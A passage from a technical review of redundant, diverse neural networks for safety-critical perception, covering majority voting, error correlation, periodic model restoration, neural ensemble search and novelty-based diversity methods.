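| Three networks, 10,000 digits | 109, 155, 89 | 56, 46, 46 | 29 | 90 | 4 |
| Three algorithms, 2,520 signs | 130, 373, 294 | 114, 93, 195 | 86 | 230 | 73 |

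The vote did not beat the best single version in any of the three cases. On the digits, the vote made 193 errors, compared with 109 for the convolutional network alone.

Machida derived the condition under which a vote does better. Voting changes the best version's result in only two situations. It corrects an error when the best version is wrong and the other two are right, and it introduces one when the best version is right and the other two are wrong. Three versions therefore beat the best one if the first situation is more common than the second. With the three algorithms, the vote corrected 20 of the convolutional network's errors and introduced 104. With the three networks, it corrected 26 errors of the expanded network and introduced 27. (Like Eckhardt and Lee, Machida counts two wrong answers as a failure even when they differ.)

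The three algorithms did badly partly because two of them were much weaker than the third, and partly because their errors were no more independent than those of the networks. The error correlations are 0.40 to 0.56 between algorithms and 0.38 to 0.46 between networks. A random forest and a convolutional network have almost nothing in common as programs, but the forest misread 82 of the 109 digits that the network misread, because badly written digits are hard for both.

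A majority vote can discard a correct answer that only one network gives. The dense network was the weakest of the three on traffic signs overall, but it recognised all 45 stop signs in the test set. Of the other two networks, one missed three stop signs and the other missed four. Two of those signs were missed by both, so a majority vote would have overruled the dense network's correct answer on those two.

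Machida also ran the convolutional network on altered copies of each digit, shifted by two pixels, rotated by 20 degrees or overlaid with noise. For 66 of the network's 109 errors, at least one altered copy produced the right answer, but the network misread at least one copy of 973 digits. With the stop signs, no altered copy produced the right answer for any of the three errors, and at least one copy was misread for 32 of the 45 signs. Machida recommends using different versions mainly to detect errors, since any disagreement proves that at least one version is wrong.

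How closely coverage tracks accuracy depends on the rule for combining the networks' answers. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) adapts both measures to systems in which three networks locate objects in images. Across all the systems tested, the correlation between coverage and detection accuracy was 0.72 when the system accepted any object that at least one network reported, 0.61 under a majority rule, and 0.41 when all three networks had to agree. Under that last rule, accuracy correlated with certainty.

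More modern networks did not remove the difficulty. *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems* (Afrin and Machida, 2024) combined two convolutional networks with a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. On small photographs in ten categories, the transformer alone was right 98.69% of the time and the three-way vote 98.67%. With a hundred categories, the transformer was right on 91.8% of pictures and the vote on just under 90%. The vote's accuracy rises to 93.4% if we leave out the 3.9% of pictures on which all three networks disagreed and the system gave no answer. The vote withheld an answer in some cases where the transformer would have been wrong, which is useful only where giving no answer is safe.

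### Restoring versions while the car drives

A model in a car can also develop errors after training, if radiation flips a bit in memory or an attacker alters its weights. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for this threat. It has three different networks, a voter and a mechanism that reloads networks from a safe copy.

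Each network is healthy, compromised (still answering, but less accurately) or not working. The mechanism reloads a network that has stopped answering as soon as the voter detects the failure. It also reloads one network at random every 300 seconds, because a compromised network may show no sign of a fault. When three networks are working, two must agree. When two are working, both must agree, or the system skips the decision. When only one is working, the system accepts its answer.

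To obtain realistic numbers, Wen and colleagues trained three well-known networks (AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet) on German traffic signs. The healthy networks had an average error rate of 6.3%. Overwriting a single weight in the first layer of each raised it to 24%. The average overlap between healthy error sets, divided by the larger set, was 0.37, about six times what independence would give. A simulation of networks failing and recovering over time then produced these reliabilities:

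| Versions | Without periodic restoration | With periodic restoration |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

Two versions seem to beat three only because a skipped decision does not count as an error. By the model's numbers, two healthy networks would disagree on about 8% of pictures and give no answer for them.

The figures for three versions are too high. The formula that Wen and colleagues cite gives the probability of a wrong majority as

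3αp(1 − α) + α²p

where p is the error rate and α the overlap. With p = 0.063 and α = 0.37, this comes to 5.3%. In their own version of the formula, a misplaced bracket multiplies the first term by p a second time, and the result is 1.1%. The same slip makes a system with all three networks compromised look more reliable (92.7%) than a system with only one compromised (88.2%). With the bracket in the right place, the three-version system drops from 90.3% to 86.1% without restoration, and from 95.3% to roughly 92% with it. That is about the same as a single network with restoration.

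The model also makes two strong assumptions about dependence. It uses the same α for every pair of networks, whether they are healthy or compromised, and it assumes that once one network has failed, the other two fail independently of each other, which gives the α². Machida's results on digits contradict the second assumption. The random forest failed on 75% of the convolutional network's errors and the support vector machine on 67%, so if they failed independently, both would have failed on 50% of those errors. Both failed on 61%, because some digits are hard for all three models.

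Wen and colleagues then tested restoration in CARLA, a driving simulator. The three versions were the small, medium and large variants of one object detector, YOLOv5. The researchers sped up the damage so that a network became compromised after 8 seconds on average, and restored one network every 3 seconds. In 40 runs of about 30 seconds each, no collisions occurred with restoration, but 33 runs had collisions without it. On one route, lengthening the interval between restorations to 5, 7 and 9 seconds led to collisions in one, two and three runs out of five, respectively.

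This is good evidence for restoration but little evidence about diversity, since both arms of the comparison used the same three detectors. The researchers also damaged each network separately, so the failures resembled hardware failures, which redundancy handles well. Reloading a clean copy repairs an altered weight, but it doesn't help when all three undamaged networks misread the same sign.

### Seed, architecture, objective and data

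Machida changed the algorithm and the architecture but trained every version on the same pictures. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made a broader comparison in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They collected 82 models for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. They paired each with the same base model, a convolutional network called ResNet-50, and counted the pictures on which exactly one of the two was right. For the main comparison, they kept only models with an accuracy of 74% to 78%, so that a model would not seem more different just because it was less accurate.

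At this accuracy, if two models erred independently, exactly one of them would be right on about 36% of pictures. The table gives the measured shares, the error correlations calculated from them, and the accuracy of each pair when its outputs are averaged.

| Difference from the base model | Exactly one right | Error correlation | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights (the seed) | 8.5% | 0.77 | 77.3% |
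| Training settings | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.77 | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture (17 networks) | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 | 77.5–79.7% |
| Objective, same pictures (SimCLR) | 12.8% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| Larger set of labelled pictures (ViT-S/16) | 12.5% | 0.65 | 79.7% |
| Objective and data together (CLIP, ALIGN) | 16.9–23.0% | 0.37–0.54 | 80.4–83.4% |

Training the same network again from new random weights changed little, and a new architecture changed somewhat more. The most different architecture was a vision transformer, at 0.60. Only the last row clearly differs from the others. CLIP and ALIGN learned by matching pictures from the web to their captions. ALIGN was right on 75.5% of pictures and ResNet-50 on 76.5%, but averaging their predictions was right on 83.4%.

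That gain came from averaging the two models' outputs, since two models cannot settle a disagreement by vote. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues first adjusted each model's stated confidence to match its accuracy. The more confident model then usually determined the result, which helped because each model tended to be confident where it alone was right. The average settled roughly 80% of disagreements correctly for ALIGN and ResNet-50, compared with roughly 60% for two trainings of ResNet-50. CLIP did better on human-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature. Networks that differed only in architecture also specialised to some extent, but not by category.

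A sufficiently different model can help even when it is much worse. Combining ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP that was only 63% accurate raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. Machida's support vector machine was also weaker than its partner, but it was trained on the same images, and the three-way vote did not take its confidence into account.

The causes are harder to separate than the table suggests, because each step down the list usually changes the earlier items too. A new objective often comes with a new architecture and new settings, and the caption-trained models changed both objective and data. Two higher-accuracy models from the same study allow a partial check. EfficientNet-B3, trained on ImageNet alone, had an error correlation of 0.67 with the base model. The figure was 0.53 for BiT, which learned from labels like the base model but on a much larger Google collection, and 0.65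 for SimCLR, which used a new objective on the original images. These results suggest that data is the stronger influence, although a handful of models is too few to be sure. Training on ImageNet labels also seems to make models' errors more alike. The CLIP model whose final layer was fitted to those labels had a correlation of 0.54 with the base model, while the CLIP and ALIGN models that never used them had correlations of 0.41 and 0.37.

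### Evidence from newer vision models

These models are now several years old, and caption training has since become common. No study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the whole comparison on current models, but several cover parts of it. Many use error consistency, or κ. *LAION-C* (2025) defines κ as the agreement beyond chance between two records of right and wrong answers, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For two versions with the same error rate, κ equals the error correlation.

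Developers rarely retrain a large vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) to get a second version. Running the same model again is cheaper, and relies on the randomness in how it picks words. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran six models three times each on pictures of tangled paths, where the answer was a sequence of eight colours. Consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V, with GPT-5.4 at 0.78. When two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, even though a great many others were possible. Three runs of one model would therefore make a poor N-version system for this task.

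*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) is the most direct recent test of varying the architecture. It used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. Ten designs had to label every pixel, with test areas kept apart from training areas. Their accuracy differed widely, and the gap between the best and the worst was eleven times the typical variation between random seeds. Yet the average overlap between two designs' sets of misclassified pixels was 0.47, and it rose to 0.54 among the four most accurate designs, which came from four different families. With one seed, all ten designs misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and every design misclassified 1,156 of these with all five seeds. Almost all of the 1,779 belonged to two of the classes.

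Architecture matters more when the pictures are damaged. *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* (Filipiuk and Singh, 2022) compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which use neither filters nor attention. Pairs from different families made more varied errors than pairs from one family. Transformers were more robust to heavy blur, but earlier work cited in the paper found them weaker under strong changes of contrast. A pair with one convolutional network and one transformer was the most robust on average. It beat a pair of convolutional networks whose second member was more accurate than the transformer.

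### The limits of varying architecture alone

In the 2021 comparison, which included 17 architectures, the most different one lowered the error correlation from 0.77 to 0.60 with the training pictures, labels and objective kept fixed. New data and a new objective together halved it. Nobody had selected those 17 architectures for making different errors, so a search program that tests hundreds and rewards difference could do better. It would have more room to improve if it could use both filters and attention, rather than only rearrange convolutional layers, because the largest differences were between architecture families.

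Selecting among classifiers helps on difficult inputs only if at least one of them gets those inputs right. No way of choosing or combining the ten designs could have correctly classified the hyperspectral pixels that all ten got wrong. Changing the training examples for the two classes involved would be a more promising first step than adding an eleventh design.

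## Neural ensemble search

*Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2020) describes a search program that trained up to 400 networks with different architectures and picked a group whose averaged predictions were good. The researchers compared these groups with deep ensembles, in which every member has the same architecture and only the random starting weights differ. Most experiments with this method date from 2020 to 2023 and used small convolutional networks, so their error rates are out of date. The experiments remain the most direct evidence on how much a group gains when a program varies only the architecture.

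### Searching for a group

Instead of a single architecture, neural ensemble search looks for M of them, α₁ to α_M, that minimise

L_val[(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)/M]

Here f₁ is the network with architecture α₁, trained separately on the training pictures, and so on for the other networks. Each network outputs a probability for every label, and the ensemble averages these probabilities. L_val is the average loss on validation pictures, which the networks did not see in training. The loss on one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right label. It is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the average loss a lot.

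This problem is too large to solve exactly. The main search space that Zaidi and colleagues used, called DARTS after an earlier search algorithm, contains about 10¹⁸ architectures, which gives about 10¹⁸⁰ ways to fill the ten places in an ensemble. Each network is a stack of small modules called cells. An architecture specifies how the points inside a cell connect and which of seven operations (several kinds of filter, two kinds of pooling, or no change) acts on each connection. Earlier work had found that training the networks separately gives better ensembles than training them jointly as one large network, although joint training would be simpler.

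Zaidi and colleagues therefore divided the work into two stages. The program first trains a pool of networks separately, then chooses M of them by forward selection. Starting with an empty ensemble, it repeatedly adds whichever remaining network gives the ensemble the lowest validation loss, until the ensemble has M networks. Choosing ten networks from 400 this way takes fewer than 4,000 comparisons, all of which reuse stored predictions, whereas an exhaustive search would have to compare more than 10¹⁹ groups. Forward selection is not guaranteed to find the best group.

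In the simpler version of the method, the pool consists of randomly drawn architectures. The other version builds the pool by evolution:

1. Train 50 random architectures. They form the first population.
2. Use forward selection to find ten members of the population that work well as an ensemble, and pick one of the ten at random as the parent.
3. Copy the parent's architecture and mutate it, usually by replacing one operation or rerouting one connection.
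4. Train the new network, add it to the population and remove the oldest member.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then select the final ensemble from every network trained along the way, including those removed.

This procedure adapts an evolutionary algorithm that takes a random sample of the population and makes the most accurate network in the sample the parent. In the adapted version, a mediocre network can become a parent if it improves an ensemble.

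### How the loss rewards difference

Neither version measures whether the members make different mistakes. A different network is chosen only if it lowers the ensemble's loss, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two pictures and two possible labels, and the ensemble so far has one member, which gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the first picture and 0.2 on the second. Its loss is 0.86, and it is wrong on the second picture. Three candidates are available as the second member:

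| Candidate | Probability of the right label on each picture | Candidate's own loss | Loss of the pair | Pair's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves like the first member | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | second picture |
| Makes the opposite mistake | 0.15, 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.64 | none |
| Makes the same mistake less confidently | 0.9, 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | second picture |

Forward selection ranks the second candidate above the first, even though the second is the weaker model, because it makes errors on different pictures. Zaidi and colleagues intended this effect. But forward selection ranks the third candidate above both, even though the resulting pair is still wrong on the second picture. A candidate can lower the loss by reducing overconfidence or by making different mistakes, and the search does not distinguish between the two.

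The researchers also tried adding a reward for diversity during selection, based on how far each member's probabilities were from the ensemble's average. With careful tuning, it helped slightly when the pool was random, but it seemed to do harm when the pool came from evolution. Other searches have since directly rewarded different errors rather than different probabilities.

### Results on clean and corrupted pictures

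The main experiments used ensembles of ten on three collections of small photographs: CIFAR-10, with ten categories, CIFAR-100, with a hundred, and Tiny ImageNet, with two hundred. The pool had 400 networks for the first two and 200 for the third. Training a CIFAR pool took 267 hours of computing on a single graphics processor (GPU). For comparison, the researchers built deep ensembles from two architectures that earlier searches had found, DARTS and AmoebaNet, and from the best architecture in a random search of the same size. They tested every ensemble on clean pictures and on pictures corrupted at five levels of severity. These are the percentages of test pictures that each ensemble got wrong:

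| Test pictures | DARTS only | AmoebaNet only | Best random architecture only | Searched, random pool | Searched, evolved pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10, level 3 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 25.1 | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| CIFAR-10, level 5 | 42.9 | 42.7 | 41.1 | 38.0 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 30.9 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 30.7 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100, level 5 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
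| Tiny ImageNet, clean | 39.1 | 38.5 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 37.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, level 5 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 70.5 | 69.9 | 70.2 |

The searched ensembles had the lowest error in every row. They beat the best deep ensemble by half a percentage point or less on clean images and by about three points or more on heavily corrupted CIFAR images.

Some of the gain on corrupted images came from the way the program selected members. All the networks trained on clean images, but the program chose the final ensembles using validation images corrupted by speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter or oversaturation. The test images had fifteen different corruptions, including fog, snow, Gaussian noise and defocus blur, but a network that copes with one kind of blur or noise may well cope with another. The best random architecture was also chosen using corrupted images, whereas DARTS and AmoebaNet were taken from the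 literature. Zaidi and colleagues report reductions in error of up to seven percentage points, from 68.5% to 61.4% on CIFAR-100. Compared with the deep ensemble built from the best random architecture, the reduction is three points, and that ensemble's error is uncertain by about three points.

In a smaller but fairer comparison, the researchers tuned the training settings for each collection and built two more kinds of ensemble, also by forward selection with corrupted pictures. One kind used the DARTS architecture throughout but varied the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. The other varied only the depth and width of the network. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the methods had similar error rates: 8.2% for the plain deep ensemble, 8.1% and 8.0% for the two new kinds, and 8.0% (random pool) and 7.7% (evolved pool) for the searched ensembles.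 On the most corrupted pictures, the error rates were 40.8% and 42.1% for the two new kinds, and 38.1% and 34.9% for the searched ensembles. Varying the operations and connections inside the cells therefore helped on corrupted pictures, beyond the benefit of selection alone.

Another test on clean Tiny ImageNet images separated the effect of varying the architecture from the effect of selection. The researchers trained one good architecture many times from different starting weights, then applied forward selection to those networks. The resulting ensemble performed better than an ordinary deep ensemble, but worse than both versions of neural ensemble search when each method trained 400 networks.

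The deep ensemble beat the searched ensemble in one case. NAS-Bench-201 is a small search space in which other researchers had already trained all 15,625 architectures three times each, so Zaidi and colleagues could look up the best one. An ensemble of its three trained copies misclassified 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.6% for an ensemble of three networks selected from an evolved pool. On CIFAR-100 the searched ensemble did better, with an error rate of 23.5% compared with 26.4%. A developer with a new task would not normally know which of 15,625 architectures is best, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that three copies of a sufficiently good network can beat three different networks.

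### How different the members were

Zaidi and colleagues attribute these gains to greater diversity. They mainly measure diversity as the share of pictures that two members label differently, averaged over all pairs and divided by the members' average error. In their opening illustration, this normalised disagreement was 0.946 for a searched ensemble and 0.767 for a deep ensemble. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the value for independent members.

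That value follows from a short calculation. Let each member have error e, let q be the probability that the second member is wrong when the first is wrong, and let m be the same-error agreement. Exactly one member is right with probability 2e(1 − q). Both are wrong with different answers with probability eq(1 − m). The labels differ in either case, so adding the two and dividing by e gives

normalised disagreement = 2 − q(1 + m)

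If the members fail independently, q is simply e, and the value is

2 − e(1 + m)

Zaidi and colleagues published their members' average loss but not their average error, e. Their CIFAR-10 ensembles misclassified about 10% of images, and single members usually do somewhat worse, so 10% to 20% is a reasonable range for e. Independent members would then score between 1.6 and 1.9, depending on how often their wrong answers matched.

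| CIFAR-10 ensemble | Normalised disagreement | Average loss of a member | Error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best random architecture only | 0.823 | 0.438 | 10.8% |
| DARTS only | 0.932 | 0.513 | 10.0% |
| AmoebaNet only | 0.947 | 0.552 | 9.7% |
| Searched, random pool | 0.948 | 0.485 | 9.4% |
| Searched, evolved pool | 0.943 | 0.493 | 9.4% |

None of these ensembles comes near independence. For the evolved pool, the probability that one member misreads a picture another has misread is q = 1.057/(1 + m), where m is the fraction of these shared errors in which both give the same wrong answer. Since m cannot exceed 1, q is at least 0.53, while independent failures would give 0.10 to 0.20. The true figure is probably higher, because wrong answers do not always match. If they matched half the time, q would be 0.70.

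The searched ensembles were also no more diverse by this measure than ten copies of AmoebaNet, but they were more accurate because their members were better. They outperformed ensembles of the best random architecture because their members disagreed more, even though those members were individually weaker. The search found a good compromise between accuracy and disagreement, but it did not find networks with an unusual pattern of errors.

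Another measure favours the searched ensembles a little more. It is the loss that would result if somebody who knew the right answers picked the best member for each picture. This loss was 0.088 for the evolved pool, 0.103 for AmoebaNet and 0.093 for DARTS, so the evolved pool more often had a member close to the right answer. A real system cannot pick that member, and the loss also falls when the members are individually better, not only when they differ more.

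The way evolution works may explain part of this. When the researchers mutated each of five architectures twenty times and trained the results, the mutants' predictions and error rates were similar to their parent's.

### Making the search cheaper

Training hundreds of networks to use three or ten takes a lot of computing, and later methods mostly tried to avoid it. Many use a supernet, a single large network that contains every architecture in the search space. Candidates use the supernet's weights, so the program can score them without training each one. Zaidi and colleagues tried this too. It saved a great deal of computing but gave worse ensembles, probably because an architecture's score with shared weights poorly predicted how well it would do after training by itself.

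Shu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling*, trained a supernet by updating one randomly chosen architecture at each step, so that all architectures received similar amounts of training. They then fitted a probability distribution that favours architectures with low validation loss, drew several groups of three from it, and kept the group with the lowest estimated ensemble loss. One of their two samplers also encourages the three architectures to differ, with adjustable strength. The search took 0.2 GPU days, compared with 0.7 for their own run of the random-pool method with only 50 networks.

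Accuracy improved very little. On CIFAR-10, the better sampler's ensemble misclassified 2.36% of the test images, three copies of DARTS misclassified 2.42%, and the random-pool ensemble misclassified 2.50%. The best and worst results differ by 14 of the 10,000 test images, and the ensemble of identical architectures again beat one of the searched ensembles.

Shu and colleagues also published the members' average error, so the independence benchmark needs no guesswork here:

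| CIFAR-10 ensemble of three | Average error of a member | Pictures on which two members differ | Normalised disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS only | 2.69% | 2.08% | 0.77 |
| Searched, random pool | 2.87% | 2.29% | 0.80 |
| Bayesian sampling, plain | 2.80% | 2.57% | 0.92 |
| Bayesian sampling, pushed apart | 2.78% | 2.27% | 0.82 |

Independent members with these error rates would score about 1.95. In the random-pool ensemble, a member that was wrong on 2.87% of all pictures was wrong on at least 60% of the pictures that another member got wrong. The error correlation between members was therefore at least 0.59, close to the lowest value that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found for any change of architecture. The plain sampler produced the most disagreement, while the sampler designed to make architectures differ more produced less disagreement but a slightly more accurate ensemble.

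Shu and colleagues' argument for why the sampling should produce diversity is also weak. They connect the spread of losses in a group to the diversity of its predictions because two models with different losses must make different predictions. However, two models can have the same loss and fail on entirely different pictures, and such pairs are the most useful for an N-version system. A spread of losses can also come from pairing a good model with a poor one whose errors include all of the good one's.

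*Multi-headed Neural Ensemble Search* (Narayanan, Zela and colleagues, 2021) reduced computation by having ensemble members share most of their layers. A common base processes the image, and several heads with different architectures each make a prediction from its output. The search took 5.0 GPU hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2 for a random-pool search over the same final layers. With three members, the error rate was 19.65% for the multi-headed network, 19.75% for the random-pool ensemble, and 19.58% for three copies of one well-chosen architecture. Varying the architecture helped only in ensembles of five or more, whereas N-version systems usually have three versions. Sharing a base is also a poor fit for redundancy, because no head can recover detail that the base has discarded, and a fault in the base affects every head.

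### Networks taken straight from a supernet

In the multi-headed design, the members share layers when in use. Networks cut from one supernet can also be alike if nobody retrains them separately. In *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch built a supernet from a ResNet-50 and cut from it eleven networks of similar size but different depth and width. Each network was right about 76% of the time on clean ImageNet pictures. They tested all 165 groups of three on the same pictures and report that averaging three networks improved on the best member by less than 0.04%, although the scale of their chart suggests that some groups gained up to half a percentage point. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023),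 attributes the lack of diversity to joint training in one supernet.

This result does not contradict that of Zaidi and colleagues, who trained every network separately, chose members for their value to the ensemble, and varied the operations as well. In their experiments, varying only depth and width produced much weaker ensembles on corrupted images.

For their tests on corrupted pictures, Rosales and colleagues used a more varied set of 14 models. Four came from architecture search, including two from the supernet, and the others were hand-designed convolutional networks and vision transformers. The researchers tested all 364 possible groups of three on pictures overlaid with lines, water drops, a checkerboard pattern or cloud-like noise. Many groups did worse than their best member even when the members' outputs were averaged. The members' average accuracy predicted a group's gain better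 than their disagreement did, and groups whose members disagreed more tended to gain less. With majority voting on clean pictures, the great majority of groups did worse than their best member, as Machida had found with digits and traffic signs.

Among the 165 groups from the supernet, those that disagreed more gained more, the opposite of the pattern in the mixed set. The members of these groups were almost equally accurate, so their disagreement could only come from errors on different pictures. In the mixed set, one weak member was enough to raise a group's disagreement.

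The mixed set also points to a limit of the DARTS and NAS-Bench-201 search spaces. They contain only convolutional networks, so no search within them could have found a transformer. When Rosales and colleagues tested single models on pictures overlaid with lines, a transformer with 28 million parameters was right on 55% of them, compared with 52% for a convolutional network three times its size and 35% for ResNet-50.

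### Searching for one architecture to copy

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work at Alibaba on systems that predict whether a customer will click on an item. Ensembles of 50 to 200 models are common in these systems, so training a full ensemble to test each candidate architecture would be far too slow. In *AgenticRS-EnsNAS*, they propose training only two copies of each candidate and calculating from these how a full ensemble would perform.

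The calculation assumes that all M members are separately trained copies of one architecture, with the same expected error E, the same variance σ² in their predictions, and the same correlation ρ between the predictions of any two. The expected squared error of the ensemble is then

E − σ²(1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M

A candidate improves on the current architecture if its value is lower. If the variance σ² is the same for both architectures, this condition becomes

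ρ_new < ρ_old − (E_new − E_old)/σ² × M/(M − 1)

With M = 100, a candidate whose single-model error is higher by 5% of σ² has to lower the correlation by a little more than 0.05 to be worth using. Testing a thousand candidates takes about 2,000 training runs, plus 100 for the winner, instead of the 100,000 needed to train 100 models for every candidate. A language model proposes the candidates, and each one that passes becomes the baseline for the next candidate.

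The condition that Chen and colleagues describe as a guarantee holds only for the true values of E, σ² and ρ, and two copies give only rough estimates of these. In their pilot study with ensembles of 50, the rule accepted about 85% of the candidates that improved the ensemble and rejected about 70% of those that made it worse. The published procedure mistakenly subtracts the two errors in the opposite order from the theorem, so as printed it sets a harder test for more accurate candidates. The paper contains theory and these pilot results, and the researchers planned full experiments for later in 2026.

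The method assumes that all members share one architecture, which matters more for an N-version system than these details. It searches for the best deep ensemble and never combines two designs, so in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, all the members are draws from the same population. Chen and colleagues leave ensembles of different architectures to future work. The correlation ρ is also measured between predictions, so it is high for two models that are both right as well as for two that share their mistakes.

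## Novelty search for networks that make different errors

Neural ensemble search rewards different errors only indirectly, through the ensemble's loss. Other methods reward difference directly, either while the networks train or when a search program chooses between architectures. Their success depends heavily on how they measure difference, because some plausible measures give high scores to networks that are usually wrong.

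### Negative correlation learning

The earliest of these methods came from regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a label. Suppose the right answer is 10 and two networks predict 8 and 13. Their average, 10.5, is closer than either prediction because one network is too low and the other too high. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, start from an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1995:

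squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

In the example this is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25. If the members' own errors stay the same, spreading their predictions further apart reduces the ensemble's error.

Yong Liu and Xin Yao turned this into a training method in the late 1990s. In negative correlation learning, all the networks train at the same time, and each has a penalty added to its error. For network i with output fᵢ, right answer t and group average f̄, training minimises

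eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − t)² + λ(fᵢ − f̄) Σ(fⱼ − f̄)

where the sum covers all the other networks. Distances from an average add up to zero, so the sum equals −(fᵢ − f̄), and the penalty comes to −λ(fᵢ − f̄)². A network can therefore reduce its penalty by moving away from the average. Training then changes each output in proportion to

(fᵢ − t) − λ(fᵢ − f̄)

and in the opposite direction. (Liu and Yao derived this as if f̄ were fixed, although each network's output affects it. Brown and colleagues showed that the correct derivation only rescales λ.)

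With λ = 0, the networks train separately. With λ = 1, the expression reduces to f̄ − t, the error of the average, which is the same for every network. In the example it is 0.5, so training lowers both predictions, including the 8 that was already too low. The networks then train as parts of one large network, which *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* gives as the reason the method tends to fit noise in the training data. Brown and colleagues adjust λ between the two extremes, and with a suitable setting got significantly better results on regression tasks than with separate training.

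Negatively correlated errors in this sense are of little use to a voter, because the method encourages errors in opposite directions on the same input, whereas an N-version system needs errors on different inputs. Networks that answer 8 and 13 are both wrong, and comparing them shows only that they disagree. With λ close to 1, a network can also remain badly wrong as long as the others compensate for it, so losing one member can make the group's combined output wrong.

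The evolutionary version, which Liu and Yao published around 2000, is better suited to voting. It evolves a population of classifiers, trains the new ones with the penalty, and selects survivors by a shared score. Each training example is worth one point, split equally among the networks that classify it correctly. If twenty networks get an example right, each receives 0.05, but if only one does, it receives the whole point. A network therefore gains most by being right where the others are wrong, and it never gains by being wrong, which is not true under some later measures of difference.

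### Novelty search and quality-diversity search

Most evolutionary searches select the candidates with the highest score, which can leave them stuck. In the usual example, a search that rewards robots for getting close to the exit of a maze may settle on robots that drive into a nearby cul-de-sac, because any route out first leads away from the exit. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search ignores the score and selects robots that end up in places no earlier robot reached. Once enough robots have visited the cul-de-sac, the search stops selecting robots for going there. The user has to define what counts as behaviour and how to measure the distance between two behaviours.

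Quality-diversity search selects for performance as well as diverse behaviour. The best-known example is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells and stores at most one candidate per cell. At each step the program picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it, and measures how the result behaves and how well it performs. The program stores the new candidate if the cell for its behaviour is empty or holds a candidate that performs worse. Another variant, local competition, rewards both novelty and outperforming the candidates that behave most similarly.

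Both kinds of search produce a collection of candidates instead of a single best one, so they are a natural source of ensembles. In *WILDA* (Cardoso, Hart and colleagues, 2021), MAP-Elites evolves shallow networks with different architectures. Each network extracts features from a picture, and one more network classifies the picture from all the features. Every answer depends on that last network, so the system is not redundant in the N-version sense. *Q(D)O-ES* (2023) uses quality-diversity search to choose an ensemble from already trained models. The rationale is that forward selection, which adds one model at a time, can miss models that are useful only in combination.

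### Evolving architectures by their errors

Different architectures often make the same errors, so it makes sense to define novelty by the errors. *Using novelty search to explicitly create diversity in ensembles of classifiers* (Cardoso, Hart and colleagues, 2021) does this without selecting for accuracy, and reports significantly better ensembles than methods that do not search for diversity. *Augmenting Novelty Search with a Surrogate Model to Engineer Meta-Diversity in Ensembles* (Cardoso, Hart and colleagues, 2022) then makes the search fast enough to cover a larger space.

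The networks are small residual networks, which are convolutional networks built from blocks that each add their result to their own input. The program represents an architecture as a list:

[J, C, O¹, …, Oʳ, D¹, …, Dʳ]

J records whether the network will train jointly with other members or separately. C is the number of filters in the first layer, from 4 to 16. r is the number of blocks, from 2 to 6. O and D give each block's output size (16 to 64) and dropout rate (0.1 to 0.9), the share of values randomly switched off during training. To compare networks, the program rescales the numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and pads shorter lists with zeros.

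The larger search proceeds as follows:

1. Create 100 random architectures.
2. Estimate how differently each one would err from every other architecture in the population and from those in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Give each architecture a novelty score, which is its average distance to its 15 nearest neighbours.
4. Add ten architectures, picked at random, to the archive.
5. Add one more to a separate elite archive, choosing the architecture with the largest total distance to those already there.
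6. Repeatedly draw groups of 50 architectures, take the most novel in each as a parent, and mutate it by adding or removing a block, changing a block's size and dropout rate, or swapping two neighbouring blocks.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for 100 generations, then keep the 40 members of the elite archive that are furthest from the rest.

Averaging over the nearest neighbours makes the score measure how crowded the area around an architecture is. The archive prevents the search from cycling between a few kinds of architecture, because a kind that has died out still counts as familiar. Only the final 40 networks are fully trained. A linear model fitted on validation pictures then weights each network's output, instead of taking an unweighted vote.

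### Predicting errors without training

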